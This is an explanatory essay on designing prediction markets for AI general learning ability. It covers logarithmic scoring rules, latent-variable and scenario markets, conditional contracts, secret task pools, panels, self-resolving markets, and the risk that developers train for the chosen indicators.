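Even a well-worded question can have a misleading price if it settles many years from now. Suppose a trader is 90% sure of YES on a question that settles in ten years, and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. She expects a YES contract to pay 90 cents on average, which is worth about 55 cents today. A NO contract is worth about 6 cents to her today, so she would buy one only if the price of YES rose above 94 cents. At any price between 55 and 94 cents, she doesn't trade, so her knowledge doesn't affect the price. If the question settled in two years, that range would shrink to between 82 and 91 cents.

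Traders can sell early if the price moves their way, which reduces the distortion somewhat. A market can also pay interest on the money it holds. Without interest, the distortion is worst for the most skilled traders, because they have the best alternative uses for their money.

Market prices can also understate how likely traders think AGI is, because some people think money may become worthless after it arrives, through catastrophe or extreme abundance. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance by the deadline and thinks money would lose its value in 40% of those cases. A YES contract then pays her something useful in only 30% of all cases, while money keeps its value in 80%. She should pay at most 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5 cents, for a contract that pays $1, even though she thinks AGI is 50% likely.

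Hedging can push the price up instead. A translator who fears losing her job to AI might buy YES at 60 cents while believing the chance is only 50%, because the contract pays out when she most needs the money. The net effect depends on who is trading, so adding a fixed number of points won't reliably correct the price of a contract on a distant AI event. Metaculus avoids these distortions by paying no money, but its forecasters also lose no money when they leave an old forecast in place.

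## Designing a market for an ability that no single question captures

The question about 20 new games covers only games, and a model could do badly at them but still be quick to learn a language or a laboratory procedure. A market on general learning ability therefore has to draw on several outcomes, and it needs a way to pay traders even though nobody will ever observe the ability itself.

### Paying traders to improve a forecast

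The usual starting point is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which lets anyone change the current forecast and pays them if the change was an improvement. The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, works out its properties. A trader who moves an event's probability from p to q receives:

b × ln(q ÷ p) if the event happens

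b × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)) if it doesn't

A negative amount is a loss. The sponsor of the market chooses b, which sets the size of the stakes.

With b at $100, a trader who moves a forecast from 50% to 80% gains $47 if the event happens and loses $92 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 80%, she expects to make about $19. If she believes it is only 60%, she expects to lose about $8 on the same move, but to gain $2 by moving the forecast to 60%. She therefore does best by reporting what she believes, at least if she trades once and cares only about her average winnings. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, point out that a trader who can return later may do better by bluffing first and then correcting the forecasts of the people she misled.

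If a second trader moves the forecast from 80% to 90% and the event happens, he gains $12. The sponsor pays the two traders $59 in total, the same amount one trader would have received for moving the forecast from 50% to 90%. The sponsor's cost therefore depends on where the forecast starts and ends, not on how many people trade. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the cost can't exceed b × ln 2, or $69.

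Choosing b is harder. Chen and Pennock call it "more art than science", because a small b lets a few trades swing the price, while with a large b even heavy trading barely moves it. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* suggests treating b as what the sponsor is willing to pay for information, so that important questions get a larger b.

### Betting on something nobody observes

*Latent variables for prediction markets*, by the forum writer tailcalled (2023), proposes using this rule for abstract abilities. One example is when AI will code better than people. Any of four events could indicate that it does: AI beats the best programmers on a benchmark, AI wins a programming competition, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson declares on his blog that it has happened, or the number of software engineers halves.

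Ordinary markets on the four events give four separate forecasts, which don't show how closely the events are linked. If the average dates are five years apart but each forecast is spread over decades, the events may come in a fixed order at five-year intervals, or in almost any order. A benchmark victory is an early warning of the other events only if they are closely linked to it.

A latent-variable market adds an unobserved quantity, Y, which stands for the ability. Each indicator gets a curve that states its probability at every value of Y, as each exam question does in item response theory. One convenient form is the probit curve:

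probability of the indicator, given Y = Φ(slope × Y + intercept)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z. An indicator with a steep slope depends heavily on Y. The model assumes that the indicators are independent once Y is fixed, so Y must account for any tendency they have to occur together.

Traders can bet on either part without having a view on the other. Someone who knows that a benchmark has shortcuts can change its curve, and a researcher who has found a better training method can bet on a higher Y.

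Every trade changes the joint forecast, which assigns a probability to each possible combination of outcomes. When the indicators resolve, the trader receives b × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) for the combination that occurred, a payment that does not depend on Y.

### A case with two indicators

Suppose two indicators each have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and Y is standard normal. Each indicator then has an 84% chance if Y is 1, a 16% chance if Y is −1, and a 50% chance averaged over all values of Y.

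To find the chance that both occur, picture each indicator as occurring when Y plus some random noise is above zero, where the noise is also standard normal and is separate for each indicator. Each sum has a variance of 2, of which they share the 1 that comes from Y, so their correlation is 1/2. A standard formula then gives the chance that both are positive:

1/4 + arcsin(1/2) ÷ 2π = 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3

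If the indicators were independent, it would be 1/4. The table shows two trades with b set to $100. The first moves the joint forecast from the one that assumes independence to the model's, and the second moves the mean of Y from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Independent | Model, mean of Y = 0 | Model, mean of Y = 1 | Payment for first trade | Payment for second trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both occur | 25.0% | 33.3% | 63.4% | +$29 | +$64 |
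| Only the first | 25.0% | 16.7% | 12.7% | −$41 | −$28 |
| Only the second | 25.0% | 16.7% | 12.7% | −$41 | −$28 |
| Neither occurs | 25.0% | 33.3% | 11.3% | +$29 | −$108 |

The first trade leaves the probability of each indicator at 50%, so it is purely a bet that the indicators will agree. A trader can't make that bet in two separate markets. The trade has an expected gain of about $6 if the model is right and an expected loss of about $6 if the indicators are independent.

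The second trade is a bet on the ability itself. It raises each indicator from 50% to Φ(1 ÷ √2), or 76%, and the trader doesn't have to decide which of them will benefit.

In tailcalled's version, traders pay their largest possible loss in advance so that nobody can default. For the first trade, the trader pays $41 and gets back $69 or nothing.

Two indicators aren't enough in practice, because different curves can produce the same joint forecast. Slopes of about 2.1 and 0.67 would give the same percentages in the third column as two slopes of 1, but the first indicator would then be a much better guide to Y than the second. tailcalled recommends at least three indicators, and preferably many.

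The post also suggests checking whether the set is good enough by dividing the rate at which the expected number of YES outcomes rises with Y by the standard deviation of that number at a given Y. The ratio should be about 1 or more. For the two indicators here it is 1.13 at Y = 0, and for eight of the same kind it would be 2.26. That improvement is real only if the indicators' errors are independent, and eight tests in the same format share many of their errors.

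### Indicators of general learning

The market's title has no effect on payments. A reader asked whether such a market would work equally well without a title, and tailcalled agreed that it would. Y is whatever the indicators have in common, so a sponsor who wants a price for general learning has to choose indicators that have that in common.

These five could serve, all applied to the same model by the same deadline:

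| Indicator | Kind of learning | How developers could produce it by preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the median first-time player at 15 of 20 new games | Finding out rules by trial | Training on many similar games |
| Raises its score by four points over 30 plays of a long board game, with a minimum final score | Improving with practice | Making the model play badly at first |
| Translates an invented language from a short grammar as well as the median adult | Learning from instruction | Training on other invented languages |
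| Works out the commands of an unfamiliar machine within 200 attempts | Exploring without a picture or grid | Training on simulated machines |
| Still follows a newly taught procedure correctly after a month | Keeping what it learned | Building a memory around that kind of procedure |

Each can be passed by preparation, but no single kind of preparation passes them all.

A careless sponsor might instead choose four tests that use coloured grids and add the invented language for variety. Those five indicators include six pairs of grid tests, whose results will probably be highly correlated, and only four pairs that combine a grid test with the language test. Because traders earn money by forecasting combinations accurately, they will give the grid tests steep curves and the language test a nearly flat one.

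With slopes of 2 for the grid tests and 0.2 for the language test, and intercepts of 0, raising the mean of Y to 1 lifts each grid test from 50% to 81% but the language test only to 58%. With these slopes, Y measures skill at coloured grids, despite its title. A trader who hears that a company has bought a million grid puzzles can profit by raising Y, and the public will see a rise in "general learning". Readers can detect the problem by checking the public curves for indicators that hardly respond to Y, but few people who quote a market price do this.

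### Index, conditional and combinatorial contracts

An index contract is much simpler because traders need to understand only one number. It might pay $1 multiplied by the share of the five indicators that come out YES, or an amount tied to the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to tailcalled, latent-variable markets are also like an index fund, since both let people bet on a whole group at once.

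But an index price is only an average. In the two-indicator case, a contract on the share of YES outcomes is worth 50 cents whether the indicators are independent or linked, so the price can't show whether traders expect AI to learn all or nothing, or some things and not others. The sponsor also has to fix the weights in advance, so a test that turns out to be easy to train for still counts in full, whereas traders in a latent-variable market can flatten its curve.

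Conditional markets show how closely two outcomes are linked. Traders might bet on whether a model will pass the language test if it scores 85% on the grid test, and they get their money back if the condition isn't met. In the two-indicator case, the conditional price would be 67 cents, compared with 50 cents if the outcomes were independent. A falling conditional price would be a useful sign that the grid test had stopped measuring anything broad.

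Hanson showed that the logarithmic rule is the only scoring rule in this family under which a bet on A given B never changes the probability of B. Someone who knows how languages relate to grids can therefore bet on that relation without taking a position on the grids.

The condition has to be as precise as any other resolution criterion, though. tailcalled gives the example of a market conditional on China declaring war on Taiwan, which would miss an undeclared invasion like Russia's of Ukraine.

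Combinatorial markets extend this to every combination of outcomes. A trader can bet that a model will pass the games and the language test but fail the board game. Hanson proved that under the logarithmic rule, with b held constant, covering all the combinations costs the sponsor no more than covering the separate questions. For five indicators that start at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most about $347 either way.

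Prices for combinations of indicators are hard to compute. Five yes-or-no indicators have 32 combinations, but 50 have about a quadrillion, and calculating exact prices generally becomes impractical. Chen and Pennock favour estimating the prices from random samples, as Yahoo!'s Predictalot system did.

A latent-variable market avoids most of this burden by assuming that the indicators are related only through Y. For ten indicators, a full joint forecast has 1,023 independent probabilities, while ten curves need 20 numbers, two for each curve. This makes the market manageable, but the forecast will be wrong wherever the indicators are related in other ways.

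Some combinatorial markets have run with real users. In *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2016) describe DAGGRE, a market funded by the American intelligence research agency IARPA. It covered foreign events from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 claims open at a time and about 300 users a month. They planned its successor, SciCast, for about 1,000 claims on science and technology. The computing is feasible on that scale, although 300 users isn't many for 100 claims.

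### Drawing the tasks after trading

The contracts so far name their tests in advance, so developers know what to train for. A sponsor can instead base payment on randomly drawn tasks. The rules describe a large pool of tasks, traders bet on the share a model will pass, and the operator freezes the model before drawing the tasks that decide the payment.

This is cheap, because testers need to run only the tasks that are drawn. At ARC Prize's rates, having 30 people try each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $570,000, but 20 tasks would cost $11,400. Luck affects the result more when the draw is small. If a model can do 70% of the pool, its result on 20 tasks has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 points on 200 tasks. Traders who want to bet on the model's ability rather than on which tasks are drawn would prefer the larger draw.

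If 20 tasks are drawn at random from a public pool of 1,000, the draw gives little protection, because a developer can prepare for all 1,000. The pool has to be secret or, better, not yet written. The rules can name the people who will write the tasks and specify what they should cover, such as equal numbers of games, languages, machines and procedures. Developers can then prepare only by making the model better at whatever tasks competent designers might think of, which is fairly close to making it better at learning.

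Designers have habits, so after three or four rounds a company will have a good idea of what they like to write, just as it learned the format of the ARC puzzles. Using new designers in each round would help.

### Leaving the answer to people

A panel can settle the abstract question directly. Five experts might study the evidence on a fixed date and vote on whether the model learns unfamiliar tasks about as efficiently as an ordinary adult. They can consider evidence that no contract could list beforehand, such as a leaked description of the training data.

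If each of the five experts on a panel has an 80% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But experts read the same leaderboards and press releases. If all five rely on one misleading score, the panel is hardly better than one person. Traders also have to forecast the judges' standards, in addition to the machine's abilities, as do forecasters on the Metaculus questions that a committee can settle.

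Self-resolving markets do without a panel by using a later trader as the judge. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe one in which people give forecasts one at a time and see all the earlier ones. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. It then pays most traders according to how much they moved the forecast towards the final one:

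b × [r × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))]

Here p is the previous forecast, q is the trader's own and r is the final one. If b is $100, a trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains about $17 if the final forecast is 80%, and loses about $9 if it is 50%. The last few traders receive a flat fee, because they trade so close to the end that they might otherwise profit by misleading the final trader.

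Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that traders start from the same beliefs and that their private information is independent given the true answer. This probably doesn't describe people forecasting AI, who mostly rely on the same public scores. The proof also assumes that the question has a true answer, even if nobody can check it. The question of whether an AI "learns as efficiently as an adult" may not have one until somebody decides which tasks count.

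Traders could also all repeat the starting forecast, in which case nobody would earn anything and the market would produce no information. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the evidence from trials of such payment schemes is limited and mixed.

An ordinary market that pays out at its own closing price would be worse. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes such a market as a bubble without a fundamental value, since a contract is worth only what the last buyers will pay. It recounts that researchers once settled a market this way because the scientific replications it covered took too long. The forecasts had been 75% accurate, but the traders had believed the market would pay out on the replication results, so their accuracy doesn't support paying out at the closing price.

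### When developers train for the indicators

| Design | What decides the payment | If developers train for the indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Index | A weighted average of named scores | It fails, since every trained score raises the payment in full |
| Latent variable | Combinations of named outcomes | Traders can correct for a few trained indicators, but not for all of them |
| Conditional | One named outcome, if another occurs | The price is informative as long as the second outcome stays untrained |
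| Combinatorial | Any combination of named outcomes | As for latent variables, with more freedom to correct |
| Random draw from a public pool | Success on the drawn tasks | It fails if developers can practise the whole pool |
| Random draw from an unwritten pool | Success on tasks written later | It holds up best, until the designers' habits become familiar |
| Panel | A vote | It depends on whether the judges find out |
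| Self-resolving | A later trader's forecast | It depends on whether later traders find out |

The index fails in the simplest way, but the latent-variable market can fail more deceptively. If a company trains for one indicator out of five, that indicator stops moving with the others. Traders flatten its curve, and Y loses little of its meaning. If the company instead trains for either all five or none, the indicators will rise or stay low together, and so become more correlated. Traders who forecast accurately will then make the curves steeper. Y will look like an excellent measure of general learning when it actually measures whether the company trained for the indicators.

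Factor analysis has the same weakness, but money may make it worse here because people who work on the training can also trade. Chen and Pennock mention a programmer who bets on a software delivery date and then speeds up or delays the work to win. A company's staff could likewise buy contracts on Y and build a training set for its indicators. Barring staff from trading would help, but their friends could trade for them.

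Most of the protection therefore comes from keeping the tasks unknown rather than from the payment formula. A sensible combination would be a latent-variable market in which each indicator is a threshold on a different category of tasks not yet written, such as passing at least 15 of 20 games or 15 of 20 language exercises. Developers could still practise the categories, so the sponsor should let the panel choose one or two of the categories after the model is frozen.

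### Objections to latent-variable markets

Some readers of tailcalled's post doubted that such a market would add much information beyond a few ordinary and conditional markets. One argued that the world is too complicated for a handful of curves to capture, so most of the useful information would come from people betting directly on Y rather than from the model's adjustments. tailcalled largely accepted this, but said the purpose is to score people's forecasts about Y when nobody can define it objectively, not to calculate Y automatically from the indicators.

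That reply works well for war or economic collapse, where no one can write a satisfactory criterion. It is weaker for learning ability if a panel can write and run new tasks, because the share of those tasks an AI passes is already a reasonable measure. The curves would then mainly add information about how widely an ability extends.

A related suggestion was to run ordinary markets and fit the latent variable to people's forecasts afterwards. Prices alone don't show how the indicators are correlated, since two indicators at 50% are compatible with anything from a 0% to a 50% chance of both occurring. Individual traders' records contain more information, but tailcalled doubted that the fit would work, because cautious traders stop trading before the price reaches the probability they believe. Traders could also bet directly on the numbers that a promised statistical analysis will produce,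 and tailcalled thought this was worth an experiment.

Another complaint is that the scale of Y is arbitrary. The payments don't determine whether high values mean good learning or bad. A trader could reverse Y along with every slope, and the joint forecast would be identical. The operator can prevent this by requiring one reference indicator to have a positive slope. The numerical values are arbitrary too, since raising the mean of Y by 1 has the same effect as leaving Y alone and raising every intercept by its slope. A chart of Y rising from 0 to 1 therefore means nothing until somebody translates it into probabilities, in this case a rise from 50% to 76% for each of the two indicators. An operator could make the scale easier to read by, for instance, setting 0 at the results of a named older model and 1 at those of a typical adult.

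These markets might also draw few traders. One reviewer noted that many dull Metaculus questions attract fewer than a few dozen forecasts, and these markets take far more effort to understand. The demonstration version made trading easier by having traders set an indicator's probability for a high and a low value of Y instead of its slope, but people still found the page confusing. tailcalled also knew of no neat way for traders to sell a position, although they can partly cancel it with an opposite bet.

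The scoring rule doesn't need many traders. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, argued that it works as a market maker when there are many traders and as a payment to an individual forecaster when there are few. Ten well-paid specialists might produce a useful price for general learning, but they would be a small survey with good incentives, and nobody would correct an error they all shared.

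### Scenarios instead of a scale

Soon after publishing the post, tailcalled came to prefer latent classes, in which Y is one of several named scenarios instead of a point on a scale. Traders give each scenario a probability and each indicator a probability within each scenario. To get the chance of a combination of outcomes, the market multiplies the indicator probabilities within each scenario, then averages the results, weighting each by its scenario's probability.

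This suits the problem of separating learning from preparation. A market on one model might look like this:

| Scenario | Probability | Passes the familiar grid test | Passes the new games |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns unfamiliar tasks quickly | 30% | 90% | 80% |
| It has practised the test formats | 50% | 90% | 20% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 5% |

The chance that the model passes the grid test is 76%. If it does, the probability of the first scenario rises only from 30% to 36%, because a practised model would pass as well. The probability then rises to 70% if the model also passes the new games, and falls to 12% if it fails them. On a single scale, the practised model would have a middling Y, and the reader wouldn't see why.

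Scenarios also match how most people already talk about the future, but somebody has to list them, and tailcalled had earlier found no good way to do it. If the sponsor offers only "Ukraine wins" and "Russia wins", a trader who expects a stalemate can't express that view. If everyone can add scenarios, the list becomes a mess, and if each trader's additions are private, the market can't combine what people know. For learning and preparation, a fixed list of three or four scenarios might be enough. Payments still depend only on the indicators, so a trader who interprets "practised" differently doesn't lose money because of it.

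### What has been built

tailcalled built a working demonstration, discussed the idea with people at Metaculus, and offered up to $10,000 towards getting it onto a real platform. A market on Manifold asked whether the site would have built-in latent variables by the start of 2025, and at one point before the deadline traders put the chance at 13%. In a later review of the post, tailcalled still wrote of seeing what would happen "if this ever gets implemented".

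By then the author had become less enthusiastic for a different reason. The author increasingly doubted that collecting forecasts was so valuable, and tracing outcomes back to their causes now seemed more useful.

No platform appears to have added latent-variable markets since, and no trial seems to have been published, although a small one could easily have escaped notice. The mathematics is much better established than the claim that people would trade well in such markets. A modest trial could test that claim without waiting for general AI. An operator could choose ten related questions that resolve within six months, then give one group of traders separate markets and another group the latent-variable version. The operator would compare the probability that each group's forecast gave to the combination of answers that occurred, and would have to repeat this on many sets of questions because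 each set produces only one combination.
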